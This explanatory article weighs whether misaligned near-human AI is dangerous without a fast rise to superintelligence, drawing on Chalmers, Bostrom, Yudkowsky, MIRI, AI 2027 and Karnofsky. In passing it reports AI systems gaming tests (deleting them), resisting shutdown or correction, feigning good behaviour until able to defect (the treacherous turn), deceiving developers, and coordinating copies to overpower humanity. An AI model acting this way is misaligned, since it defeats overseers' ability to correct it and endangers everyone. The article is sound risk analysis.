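# Is misaligned human-level AI dangerous without a fast rise to superintelligence?

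## The question and the terms it turns on

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly all the cognitive work a capable human can. A well-known argument, with roots in the 1960s, is that AGI is dangerous because of what might come after it. An AGI could help build a better system, which could help build a still better one, and machines could soon be far beyond human ability and control. Critics often reply that no such rapid rise is coming, and many conclude from this that AI poses no great threat.

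That conclusion needs a further step. Whether the rise to superintelligence will be fast is a separate question from whether a misaligned AI near human level could do catastrophic harm without a fast rise. People who agree on the speed can still disagree about the harm, and some of the confusion comes from the terms they use.

### The vocabulary

There is no agreed test for AGI. Roughly, it is a single system that a firm could employ remotely as its bookkeeper, programmer or contracts lawyer, and that would do each job about as well as a competent person. The RAND study *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) collects definitions that range from doing most economically valuable work to matching the best professionals at virtually every cognitive task. "Near human level" is also an average over uneven skills. A system could be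 far better than people at finding software flaws but worse at planning a month's work. Sarma and colleagues therefore warn that dangerous abilities in cybersecurity, biological research or persuasion may arrive before AGI does, by any definition.

A superintelligence (ASI) is more capable than large organisations of humans across nearly all cognitive work. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, does not qualify because it only plays Go. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on the routes from artificial general intelligence to superintelligence, sets the threshold at a system that outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years, and does so in a tenth of the time. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) instead set it at a system at least as far above the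 most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse. How long the rise to superintelligence takes depends partly on which threshold is used.

An AI is misaligned when it pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend and would reject. A small example is a coding agent that is told to make a program pass its tests and deletes the tests instead. A large one comes from the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro, cited in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016). He argued that even the simple goal of playing chess well could be unsafe, because a capable enough system might hoard the world's resources to play better.

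Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from about human level to far beyond it. If an AGI appeared in January and an ASI in March, the takeoff would last two months. Writers disagree about what counts as fast. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) used the word for takeoffs lasting minutes, hours or days, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, writing in 2008, expected weeks or less once self-improvement had passed a critical point. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) treats both statements as canonical. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a paper on international law, draws the line between months and years. A usable compromise is to call a takeoff fast if it lasts from days to about a year, and to give an author's own measure wherever it differs. Without that measure, a forecast of a three-year rise would seem sceptical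 compared with Bostrom's view and alarmist compared with almost everyone else's.

Takeoff speed is how quickly an AI's intelligence increases, not how quickly the world around it changes. Gopal Sarma (2017) argues in *Brief Notes on Hard Takeoff, Value Alignment, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition* that the word "explosion" is misleading because it suggests visible upheaval. A superintelligent AI could exist for some time before the world looked any different.

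Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is AI contributing to research that produces better AI, which then contributes more. A language model that writes part of the code for training its successor is a modest and now ordinary case. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that, as of May 2026, the company's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase. Anthropic reserves the term RSI for a system that designs and develops its successor with no human help, and says this has not yet been reached. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord uses the term for the whole range, including cases where humans still do nearly all the work and cases where the gains soon die out. By his definition, RSI has already begun.

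An intelligence explosion is recursive self-improvement (RSI) strong enough that AI progress keeps getting faster for a sustained period. Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) distinguishes this from a fast takeoff and from a concentrated takeoff, in which one actor ends up with much more powerful AI than anyone else. A fast takeoff could still leave several companies or countries with similarly powerful AI.

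### Good's argument and its missing step

The idea of an intelligence explosion comes from the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he imagined a machine that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could build others better than itself. Good concluded that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'", which would soon leave human intelligence far behind.

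Good's abstract opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. He called it the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Later quotations often drop this condition, though a Gizmodo article on Good includes it.

The weak point is the word "unquestionably". A machine that can design a better one might make it only slightly better, and the process keeps going only if each improvement leads to enough further improvement. Chalmers called this assumption the proportionality thesis, which holds that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If every generation of AI designs a successor 10% more capable than itself, capability doubles in about eight generations and grows a hundredfold in about 49. But in the failure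 Chalmers describes, a 10% gain leads to only a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. The total gain then never passes about 21%, however many generations follow, so this kind of recursive self-improvement doesn't get near ASI.

The thesis could fail because of diminishing returns. It could also fail if there is a ceiling on intelligence not far above the human level, though Chalmers finds little to recommend that idea. Or a more intelligent machine could be no better at designing machines.

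Even if the thesis holds, it does not imply any particular timing. Forty-nine generations would take nearly a century at two years each, but less than a year at a week each. Chalmers therefore claimed only that ASI would follow "soon after" AI passes the human level, by which he meant within decades, though he allowed that years would not be an unreasonable guess. To get a faster rise, he had to add the premise that the machines will run on hardware much faster than human brains. Ord calls the length of one round the "generation time" and makes it a pivotal quantity in his growth equations. Good's reasoning makes an intelligence explosion a serious possibility, but it does not establish the rise in days or weeks that Bostrom and Yudkowsky had in mind.

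### From explosion to catastrophe

An explosion is not yet a disaster. To get from one to the other, the usual argument needs three premises:

1. Developers build a misaligned AGI.
2. That AGI, or the developers who use it, quickly reaches ASI, and the ASI is misaligned too.
3. Nobody can stop the ASI from acting on its goals.

If all three hold, a catastrophe follows. Barrett and Baum give a longer version in five steps: (1) humans create a "seed AI" that can improve itself; (2) it takes off; (3) the takeoff produces ASI; (4) the ASI gains a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to impose its will on everyone else; and (5) it uses that lead to cause a global catastrophe. Under these steps they list six conditions, all of which must be met. For example, containment and the attempts to give the AI safe goals must both fail.

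Premise 2 involves both the speed of AI progress and whether new systems inherit misalignment from earlier ones. That inheritance has to be argued for, because a developer who found a fault in one generation might correct it before the next. Anthropic suggests that the rare misbehaviour of present models could compound as models build their successors, becoming more frequent and harder to understand. Ord raises the possibility that a single unaligned AI could deliberately corrupt all the systems that come after it. Speed makes both problems worse because it leaves people less time to look for faults.

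The usual argument for premise 3 is that human oversight stops working on systems much more capable than the overseers. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, point out that developers have so far relied on people to spot and penalise bad behaviour, which stops working once people can no longer notice or understand what the AI is doing. Luuk disputes how quickly the premise could come true. He argues that an ASI would still need knowledge and permissions it lacks, and that greater intelligence would not make physical experiments run faster. He exempts purely digital work, where trial and error is fast, and does not deny that a sufficiently clever system could exploit flaws in existing infrastructure.

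Refuting a premise blocks this argument but does not show that misaligned AI is safe, because there may be other routes to the same outcome. Barrett and Baum note that other AI scenarios may also cause great harm. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) describes one such route, in which some AI systems become able to do many important tasks at or above human level, some of those systems develop goals that conflict with human goals, they seek power to achieve those goals, and humanity permanently loses control. This description includes no claim about how fast any of the steps happens.

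### The dependence claim

The three-premise argument and the usual reply to it draw on three claims that people can accept or reject separately. The first is that a misaligned ASI would be catastrophic. The second is that the rise from AGI to ASI will be fast. The third, which is seldom stated, is that a misaligned AGI near human level poses only limited danger unless it has a rapid path to ASI. We can call this the dependence claim, since it makes the danger depend on a fast rise.

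People often assume, without saying so, that only superintelligence could cause an existential catastrophe. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which maps the reasoning of speakers who discuss AI risk, finds ten who argue that there is no credible near-term path to superintelligence and that existential catastrophe is therefore neither imminent nor credible. Their conclusion depends on this assumption. In Carlsmith's experience, some people assumed that existential risk required some combination of rapid takeoff and self-improvement because earlier writing had emphasized them so heavily.

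The claim rests on two arguments. The first is that an AI no smarter than a capable person may also be no harder to stop. Carlsmith grants that some corrections might be easy, as when a laboratory notices that a system has tried to open a Bitcoin wallet and shuts it down. The second is that a slower rise leaves more time. Two of the speakers in *Why They Disagree* reason that without a fast takeoff society can observe, debate and respond to the early signs, and *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* says that a fast one would leave very little time to solve the control problem. This second argument is weaker than it sounds, because a slow rise can still end in a misaligned ASI and extra years help only if people use them.

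A little probability makes the logic exact. Suppose that someone has built a misaligned AGI. Let *f* be the chance that the rise is fast, *a* the chance of catastrophe if it is, and *b* the chance of catastrophe if it is not. Then

P(catastrophe) = *f* × *a* + (1 − *f*) × *b*

The dependence claim says that *b* is small. Suppose, for illustration, that *a* is 50% and a sceptic persuades everyone to lower their estimate of *f* from 60% to 10%. If *b* is 1%, the estimated chance of catastrophe drops from about 30% to about 6%. If *b* is 40%, it drops only from 46% to 41%. The size of the drop is the change in *f* multiplied by the difference between *a* and *b*, so doubting a fast rise is reassuring only to the extent that the dependence claim is true.

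### Four positions

Views on speed and views on dependence combine into four main positions. Bostrom and Yudkowsky, in the works already mentioned, hold that a rapid rise creates the danger. Carlsmith holds that misaligned AI could be catastrophic without one. The researcher Tom Davidson falls between the extremes on speed. In his 2023 model of takeoff, as summarised by Sarma and colleagues, even partial automation of research speeds up further progress, and AI may go from helping researchers slightly to replacing them fully within a few years. The model doesn't address whether the danger depends on that speed. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), expect change slow enough for societies to adapt to. Luuk's position is close to theirs because he thinks restricting what AI systems can do and know is the better safeguard at any level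 of capability, though his argument is more about how fast an ASI could do harm than about whether one will appear.

| Position | Speed of the rise to ASI | Misaligned AI near human level, with no rapid rise | Holders |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rapid rise creates the danger | Minutes to weeks | A secondary worry; the argument runs through ASI | Bostrom; Yudkowsky |
| Near-human AI is dangerous without a rapid rise | The argument does not depend on it | A serious threat | Carlsmith |
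| The rise is continuous but fast by historical standards | A few years | Left open; the danger grows with capability | Davidson |
| No rapid rise, and people can contain near-human AI | Slow, or it stalls | A limited threat, given sensible restrictions | Narayanan and Kapoor; Luuk |

A finding that self-improvement soon stalls would undermine most of the case Bostrom and Yudkowsky made and strengthen Narayanan and Kapoor's. It would affect Carlsmith's much less, because his depends more on what near-human systems can do and how well people manage to contain them.

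## The view that a rapid rise to superintelligence creates the danger

Good asserted that machines able to design machines would set off an intelligence explosion, and later writers tried to supply the reasons. David Thorstad, a philosopher who rejects the idea, lists Chalmers and Bostrom among those who have defended it at length, and Yudkowsky developed much of it outside academia. Chalmers argues that superintelligence will probably follow human-level AI, Yudkowsky that the rise could be fast, and Bostrom that whoever reaches superintelligence first could end up controlling the world.

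### Chalmers's three premises

Chalmers writes "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for superintelligence. His argument has three premises:

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

He uses "before long" to mean within centuries. Each premise also holds only if there are no "defeaters", which are events or choices that stop a system from using its abilities.

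Two arguments support the first premise. The first is that the brain is a machine, so a close enough simulation of one should behave as intelligently as the original. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who can plan ahead, should be able to do so much faster. Chalmers's 2010 forecast now looks cautious. He would have been surprised to see human-level AI within thirty years, though he thought it more likely than not by 2100.

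The second premise depends on whether people make the first AI by a method they can improve to produce greater intelligence. Chalmers points out that human reproduction produces human-level intelligence, but that having better sex would not produce smarter babies. Copying a brain has the same limit, because a more accurate copy would be no smarter than the original. With machine learning, developers can keep improving the results by using better algorithms or longer training runs. Today's AI comes from machine learning, so this premise looks stronger now than when Chalmers wrote.

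The third premise is Good's step. It depends on the proportionality thesis, which only has to hold until AI reaches superintelligence. Chalmers suspects that a 10% gain in one generation would lead to a larger gain in the next, because small differences in design ability among people seem to lead to large differences in what they design. His example compares Alan Turing, who designed a computer, with an average person, who designs nothing of importance.

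Chalmers also shows that the argument doesn't depend on a single quantity called intelligence, only on some ability that can be used to improve itself, such as programming. But an explosion in programming skill threatens people only if it brings other abilities with it, such as persuasion or military planning, and Chalmers regards it as an open question how closely such abilities go together. He suspects that enough of them do, partly because a system that was very good at designing systems could design others with the skills it lacked.

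The fast hardware that Chalmers relies on for a quicker rise could itself keep improving. Suppose a machine needs two years of its own working time to design one that is twice as fast and 10% more intelligent. The first round takes two years, the next takes one, the next six months, and the total never passes four years. Physical limits would eventually end the series, but perhaps far above the human level. In a 2012 reply to 26 commentators, Chalmers made speed part of the definition of the explosion, describing it as "a rapid increase in intelligence to superintelligence".

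The defeater he takes most seriously is a lack of will. A war or an energy shortage could halt progress, but so could a decision not to build AI+ or a government ban. When he discussed this with cadets and staff at West Point, the US military academy, they agreed that their government would not ban it, for fear that a foreign power would build it first. An AI+ might also decline to build a successor that would not serve its interests, though one willing system could be enough to continue the progress if it came first.

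Chalmers leaves open whether superintelligence would be good or bad. He thinks the values of such systems may largely determine the outcome.

### Bostrom's equation and the decisive lead

Bostrom's account of how fast the climb would be starts from an equation, which *Superintelligence 6*, a guide to one chapter of his book, gives as

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

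Optimisation power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. To illustrate, suppose a laboratory's researchers supply 100 units of effort a month, and raising the system's intelligence by one point takes 100 units. The system then gains one point a month. If the AI starts to supply another 900 units a month, the gain rises to ten points a month. But if each point by then takes 1,000 units, the system still gains only one point a month.

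Bostrom expects the top of the fraction, optimisation power, to grow faster than the bottom. At first people do nearly all the work. As the system improves, it attracts more people and money and also does more of the work itself, until it contributes more to its own improvement than everyone else put together. Bostrom calls this point the crossover. From then on, every gain in the system's intelligence also increases optimisation power, because the system now does most of the work, rather than human researchers, whose intelligence stays the same.

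He also gives reasons why the denominator may stay low. A new system might have access to plenty of computing power and text that its predecessors had not used. The gap in intelligence between a dull person and Einstein may also be small compared with the gap between Einstein and a superintelligence, so an AI could cross the human range quickly.

Some of these reasons are stronger than others. Spare computing power and unread text can each help only once, and developers have already used much of both. Effort on many other technologies has also grown enormously without explosive progress. The crossover sets AI apart, but Bostrom's argument about it is qualitative. He has no measurement of how much optimisation power would rise at that point, or how fast recalcitrance would rise against it.

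Speed matters to Bostrom because it turns a small lead into a decisive strategic advantage. A project with a six-month lead is never very far ahead of its rival if the climb to superintelligence takes ten years, but if the climb takes a month, the leader finishes before the rival has begun and can prevent it from ever starting. *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* describes this as a compounding advantage, since a system that raises its own intelligence also gets better at raising it further. Outsiders might miss the early stages because the process may need little from outside the project. But the gains have to stay inside the project, because the lead shrinks if a rival can steal the model, hire the researchers or copy the method.

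The speed of the takeoff also affects how much anyone else can do to respond. In a fast takeoff, Bostrom writes in *Superintelligence*, "Nobody need even notice anything unusual before the game is already lost", and the outcome depends entirely on preparations people have already made. A moderate takeoff, lasting months or years, gives people some chance to respond, but they can't be confident that the response will work.

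### Yudkowsky's returns on reinvestment

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky treats self-improvement as an investment problem. An AI uses some of its thinking to get better at thinking, and he calls the resulting improvement the returns on cognitive reinvestment. If the returns exceed what the AI put in, it can reinvest the gain and repeat the process on a larger scale.

He illustrates the idea with the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite bricks that the physicist Enrico Fermi ran in Chicago on 2 December 1942. When a neutron splits a uranium atom, the atom releases more neutrons, which can split more atoms. The number *k* is the average number of new neutrons each neutron leads to. The reaction grows if *k* is above 1 and dies away if it is below 1. Fermi's pile had a *k* of 1.0006, and its neutron level doubled every two minutes until he shut it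 down after 28 minutes.

It grew that slowly only because about 0.6% of the neutrons come late, from the decay of fission products. If the prompt neutrons alone had given a *k* of 1.0006, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. The speed therefore depends on both how much each round returns and how long a round takes. Yudkowsky warns that he is not arguing from analogy, and he points out one large difference, which is that the bricks in a pile do not push a control rod back out, while an AI might resist attempts to control it.

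He then describes three cases. In the first, returns shrink so quickly that the process fizzles. If gains grew only with the logarithm of the work, an AI that did 1,000 units of work would gain 3 (in base 10), and reinvesting those 3 would raise its gain only to about 3.001. In the second, *k* is slightly above 1, as it seems to have been for the world economy, and AI speeds up growth gradually. He attributes roughly this view to the economist Robin Hanson, his opponent in a long-running debate. In the third, each round produces much more than went into it, the rounds are short, and the result is an intelligence explosion.

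Yudkowsky expects an AI to prefer investments with quick returns. An investment that returns 0.1% an hour, reinvested every hour, grows about 6,300-fold in a year, far more than one that returns a hundredfold over the same year. An AI would therefore rewrite its own code or rent (or steal) more computing power long before it built a chip factory. He did not commit to a length for the whole rise to superintelligence, which he wrote might take months or years, or days or seconds.

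One reason he gives for expecting large returns is that human brains are poor at much of what people now use them for. By 2013 a chess program far stronger than the former world champion Garry Kasparov ran on 2.8 billion operations a second, less than a millionth of a common estimate for the brain. Another reason is that humanity applies much less thought to AI research than a population its size could, since few people are scientists, fewer work on the relevant problems, and many duplicate each other's work. A well-funded project might be able to buy enough computing power to match those researchers.

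The step from intelligence to physical power is the part of his scenario that looks weakest today. His AI learns to predict how proteins fold, orders custom proteins from a laboratory by email, and uses them to build molecular machinery. AlphaFold, a specialised program, largely solved the prediction of protein structures in 2020, but no such machinery followed. The general claim that a clever enough system would find some quick route to physical power has therefore lost its most concrete illustration, though it doesn't depend on that example.

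The idea of a threshold is also older than Yudkowsky's comparison. In *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) find it in the work of the mathematician John von Neumann. In the late 1940s he began to ask how machines could reproduce, and concluded that below a critical size they could build only simpler machines, while above it the process could become "explosive". Zhang, Yuan and Zhang judge that current systems are still below such a threshold. When a language model repeatedly criticises and revises its own work, the gains usually stop after a few rounds. But that evidence concerns systems improving on their own, and an AI working with human researchers might do better.

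### The argument from human evolution

Yudkowsky's main evidence for high returns is the history of the human brain. Natural selection improved the brains of human ancestors by the same crude means for millions of years. He argues that if each gain in intelligence had been much harder to find than the last, progress should have slowed. But it did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus*, an earlier ape-like ancestor, to *Homo erectus*. Brain size rose in a straight line or somewhat faster. If gains had become that much harder to find, other species should also have nearly caught up with humans, just as millions of species use poison and none dominates.

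Evolution did not get better at design during this process, so Yudkowsky reasons that a designer that does improve with each gain should speed up.

One objection is that selection for intelligence may have grown stronger over time and so hidden the falling returns. Yudkowsky agrees that it almost certainly grew stronger, but he replies with an argument from population genetics. A mutation that raises fitness by a fraction *s* has a chance of about 2*s* of spreading through a population of *N*, and takes about 2 ln(*N*)/*s* generations to spread. For a 3% advantage in a population of 500,000, that means a 6% chance and 875 generations. If the advantage from each new mutation had shrunk very far, few mutations would have spread and brains would have more or less stopped improving.

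This shows that the returns in fitness held up, which is not quite the same as returns in intelligence. People competed with others who were also getting smarter, so a small advantage in ability could have kept producing a large advantage in offspring. Yudkowsky concedes this for sexual selection, where everyone tries to mate with whoever seems even slightly smarter. Humans also differ from chimpanzees partly because they accumulate knowledge across generations, and a species may gain that ability only once. Finally, people could only observe a history in which intelligence evolved, however unlikely that was.

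Even without these objections, the argument doesn't show that the rise would be rapid. If intelligence grows in proportion to the total effort spent on it, and effort grows in proportion to intelligence, then intelligence grows exponentially. It doubles at regular intervals, but we can't infer from the fossil record whether that interval would be a week or a decade. Evolution also tested its designs on large populations of animals at once, whereas an AI company has a limited number of chips to test ideas on. The record gives good reason to doubt that there is a barrier just above the human level, but much less reason to think that AI will advance far beyond that level within months.

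### The case in 2025 and 2026

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky works, restated the view for general readers in 2025 in *The Problem*. Its central claim is that AI progress won't stop at the human level and that AGI is likely to lead quickly to ASI. It argues that transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons can fire, and that giving an AI ten times the computing power sometimes only requires connecting ten times as many chips, while the width of the birth canal limited the growth of the human brain. Its main precedent is Go, where programs went within a year from never having won a match against even the weakest professionals to never losing one against the best.

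Go is a favorable example for this view because a program can play millions of games against itself, and the rules decide who won. AI research has no score that is as easy to get or as certain, and many of its experiments take days or weeks on scarce chips. Go does show that programs can pass through the human range without pausing, at least where they can practice easily.

MIRI argues separately that superintelligence would be dangerous. To finish a long task, a system has to keep pursuing its goal when something unexpected gets in the way. Stockfish, a chess program, changes its plans when its opponent interferes but keeps trying to win. A much more capable system would treat people who might switch it off or change its goals as obstacles too. Developers cannot choose or check the goals that AI systems acquire in training, so MIRI expects those goals to be wrong. Its research leaders put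 the chance of human extinction above 90% unless governments respond aggressively and soon. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, made the same case in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025).

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published AI 2027, a dated scenario about a fictional company called OpenBrain. In a supplement, *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) broke the rise to superintelligence into stages. They assumed that the first stage arrives in March 2027 and that the company gets no extra computing power for training.

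| Stage | Median date | Research speed-up | Time to the next stage with human researchers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder: does the best coder's work, but faster and in many copies | March 2027 (assumed) | 5 times | 15% chance of none; otherwise 4 years |
| Superhuman AI researcher: the same for all AI research | July 2027 | 25 times | 19 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher: vastly better than the best human researcher | November 2027 | 250 times | 95 years |
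| ASI: vastly better than the best human at every cognitive task | April 2028 | 2,000 times | – |

A speed-up of 5 means that one week with AI brings as much progress in algorithms as five weeks without it. Coding goes about 100 times faster, but the overall speed-up is much smaller because researchers still have to choose experiments and wait for the results. The dates come from dividing the time humans alone would need by the speed-up. Nineteen years of human work would take about nine months at 25 times the speed and about four weeks at 250 times. The forecast of four months falls in between because the speed-up grows during that period.

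The result is a takeoff of about a year from superhuman coder to ASI. But Kokotajlo and Lifland acknowledge that the inputs are largely guesses. Their 80% range for how long humans working alone would take to close the last gap is 2.4 to a million years. Their range for the arrival of ASI runs from June 2027 to after 2100, which leaves ample room for a long stall. Critics also object that a shortage of computing power would slow progress. Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario, answers in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* that better researchers get more out of the same chips, and that about half of the growth in AI since 2020 came from such improvements in algorithms.

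The forecasters have since revised their numbers several times. In AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025), they predicted that coding would be fully automated three to five years later than they had previously forecast, mainly because they had overestimated how much AI would speed up research before that point. Lifland, whose median had been a one-year takeoff, now gave a 30% chance that ASI would follow within a year of automated coding and a 60% chance within three years.

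The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median date for automated coding earlier again, from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August 2026 the project estimated that real progress was running at 70–90% of the scenario's pace. The same update lowered the estimated probability of very fast takeoffs, because the model now included the time it takes to train a new system before better algorithms have any effect. So the forecasters have become more confident that automated coding is near, but they expect a less sudden rise after it than they did in 2025.

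### Why there may be only one try

Developers can spot bad behaviour and train it away only because everyone survives the failures. MIRI argues that many of the problems that matter for superintelligence do not appear in weaker systems, so developers will first meet them in a system strong enough to resist correction. They would have to solve them "on the first critical try".

Bostrom argues that tests on weaker systems could be misleading. A misaligned AI that is too weak to resist has good reason to behave well, because bad behaviour would lead its developers to retrain it or shut it down. It would act on its real goals only once it could get away with doing so, which Bostrom calls the treacherous turn. A long record of good conduct would be weak evidence of alignment, since a patient misaligned system would produce the same record as an aligned one.

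A fast rise increases the danger because it widens the gap between the last system that people tested properly and the first one they cannot control. If a thorough safety review takes three months, a two-year rise leaves time for eight reviews of successively stronger systems, but a two-month rise ends before the first review is finished. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse similarly worry that rapid change leaves institutions no time for slow trial and error.

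But even in a slow rise, some system would be the first able to overpower its developers, and the methods that worked on its predecessor would have to work on it too. Extra time helps a lot if the two systems are very similar, but less if the dangerous behaviour appears only when it can succeed.

### Who accepts the dependence claim

All of these writers treat ASI as the main route to catastrophe, except Chalmers, who does not rank the routes. They may still think AI near human level would be dangerous without a rapid path to ASI, and Chalmers clearly does. He says that artificial systems might cause disasters on the scale of a global war along the way, and that these could stop the climb to superintelligence.

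MIRI comes closest to accepting this view. It describes lower levels of capability as "passively safe" and grants that an AI's resistance to interference may be only a nuisance while the AI is less intelligent than humans. Its argument depends on ASI being built, but not on how quickly. On that argument, a rise that took fifteen years would be as deadly as one that took a month if developers still had no reliable way to give an AI the right goals. The title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also sets no condition on speed.

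Yudkowsky's 2013 scenario is less clear-cut. The AI becomes unstoppable once it can build its own advanced technology, and he adds that superintelligence would probably follow "if not already present", so he allows that an AI might become unstoppable before it was superintelligent. Things also go wrong before ASI in AI 2027, where an AI researcher called Agent-4 is already deceiving its developers when it begins to shape its successor, Agent-5. The final catastrophe in that story still requires ASI.

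Bostrom's case depends most on speed, because a lead of a few months becomes decisive only if rivals cannot catch up during the rise to superintelligence. If that rise took decades, this part of his argument would be much weaker, but MIRI's question of whether anyone could control the resulting systems would remain.

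## The view that misaligned AI near human level is dangerous without a rapid rise

Carlsmith and others doubt MIRI's view that AI is "passively safe" at lower levels of capability. Even if an AI were no cleverer than a capable person, anyone with enough chips could run millions of copies of it. Each copy might also work faster than a human and never need to sleep. A single misaligned AGI might be as easy to stop as a single criminal, but people may have to deal with a population of such AGIs.

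### Karnofsky's argument from numbers

The best-known version of this argument is Holden Karnofsky's 2022 essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on Cold Takes. Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, sets aside whether AIs would ever attack people and asks what would happen if they did. By "defeat" he means killing, enslaving or forcibly containing everyone. He finds Bostrom's superintelligence scenario plausible but thinks the danger doesn't depend on it. He compares the AIs to a huge and growing population of highly skilled humans on another planet who are trying to bring down our civilisation using only the Internet.

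The numbers come from the gap between the cost of training an AI and the cost of running it. Training takes so much computing power that a developer who switched the same amount to running the finished system could run a vast number of copies:

copy-years = training compute / (compute per second per copy × 3.15 × 10⁷)

Karnofsky assumed that training takes 10³⁰ operations and that each copy needs 10¹⁴ operations a second to run. With as many operations as training took, the developer could run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 320 million copies for a year. That is more than 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces, and about 6% of the world's working-age population.

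Karnofsky treats this as a starting point. The copies could earn money to rent more chips and find ways to run more copies on each chip, which might soon bring their number into the billions even if none of them became more intelligent. But the argument still relies on the number of AIs growing quickly, so it is less independent of speed than it first appears.

### The sum with current figures

Both of Karnofsky's inputs were assumptions about an AI built around 2036. He based them on a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra that used biological comparisons, such as the computing power of the brain, to estimate what such an AI would need. We can now replace both inputs with estimates for real systems.

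Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, estimates that the largest known training run, for the model Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, 2,000 times fewer than Karnofsky assumed. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (October 2025) estimates that OpenAI's GPT-5 needs 100 to 600 billion operations to produce one token, which is a word or part of a word. A person thinking at 380 words a minute produces about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, or roughly eight a second. At 300 billion operations per token, a copy thinking at that speed needs 2.5 × 10¹² operations a second. The computing power used to train Grok 4 could therefore run such copies for a total of about 6.3 million copy-years.

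That may be too generous, because a GPT-5 token may accomplish less than a token of human thought. On software tasks that take a person an hour, GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens, while a person would think about 30,000 tokens in that time.

| Assumptions | Training compute (operations) | Compute per copy (operations a second) | Copy-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky, 2022 | 10³⁰ | 10¹⁴ | 320 million |
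| 2025 figures, 30,000 tokens per hour of human work | 5 × 10²⁶ | 2.5 × 10¹² | 6.3 million |
| 2025 figures, 100,000 tokens per hour | 5 × 10²⁶ | 8.3 × 10¹² | 1.9 million |
| 2025 figures, 1 million tokens per hour | 5 × 10²⁶ | 8.3 × 10¹³ | 190,000 |

The drop from Karnofsky's figure is due entirely to training compute. Running a copy takes less compute than he assumed, by a factor of 40 in the second row. The 2025 figures depend most on how many tokens an hour of human work requires. That number varies by a factor of about 33 across the table, while the estimate of operations per token varies only by a factor of six. If the first AGI reached human level only by reasoning at great length, the last row would be the best guide.

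A developer's total stock of chips may be a better basis than its largest training run for estimating how many AI workers it could operate. Using total chips, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI could have run about 7 million "digital workers" in late 2025, with a 90% range from 400,000 to 300 million. These workers could have done only the tasks GPT-5 could already do, so the estimate is not a count of AGIs.

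Epoch AI's *Data Insights* (November 2026) found that the capacity of the world's chips to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year. Training compute has been growing about fivefold a year, and at that rate a training run would reach Karnofsky's 10³⁰ operations less than five years after Grok 4. *Counting AGIs*, a 2024 survey of estimates like his, projects that power shortages will slow this growth from 2030, delaying a run of that size until around 2034.

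On the 2025 figures, the first population of AGIs would be much smaller than Karnofsky's. Six million copies would outnumber the staff of the leading AI laboratories by several hundred to one but equal only about 0.1% of the world's working-age population. They could transform AI research, but it is less clear that they could win a war against everyone else.

Speed could make up some of the difference. *Counting AGIs* quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who expects millions of copies that each work at 10 to 100 times human speed. A group that thinks ten times faster than its opponents gets ten days of planning for each of theirs. But it still has to wait as long as anyone else for a factory to be built or an experiment to finish.

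### Whether the copies would act together

Millions of AIs that pursue a common plan are far more dangerous than millions that each do a separate job. Karnofsky assumes a common plan, starting from the premise that people "for some weird reason" keep building AIs that coordinate to overthrow them. His argument therefore shows what such AIs could do, but little about how likely they are to exist.

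*How Deadly Will Roughly-Human-Level AGI Be?*, a forum discussion from the same year, tries to justify the assumption. The opening post describes a hypothetical colony of "ems", human minds emulated on computers. Because they are all copies of one person, they share the same values and might work together extraordinarily well. The post concludes that AIs at roughly human level could kill everyone before anything much more intelligent existed, provided they gained control of enough computing power.

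The post also reports Yudkowsky's answer that emulations of human geniuses could "very likely" improve themselves enough to set off recursive self-improvement. So he agrees that AI near human level would be deadly, but for his usual reason, that it would soon become far more intelligent. That doesn't help the case against the dependence claim. The post adds that even if self-improvement failed, so many fast researchers could probably develop a technology capable of ending the world. The case needs this step, but the post gives almost no evidence for it.

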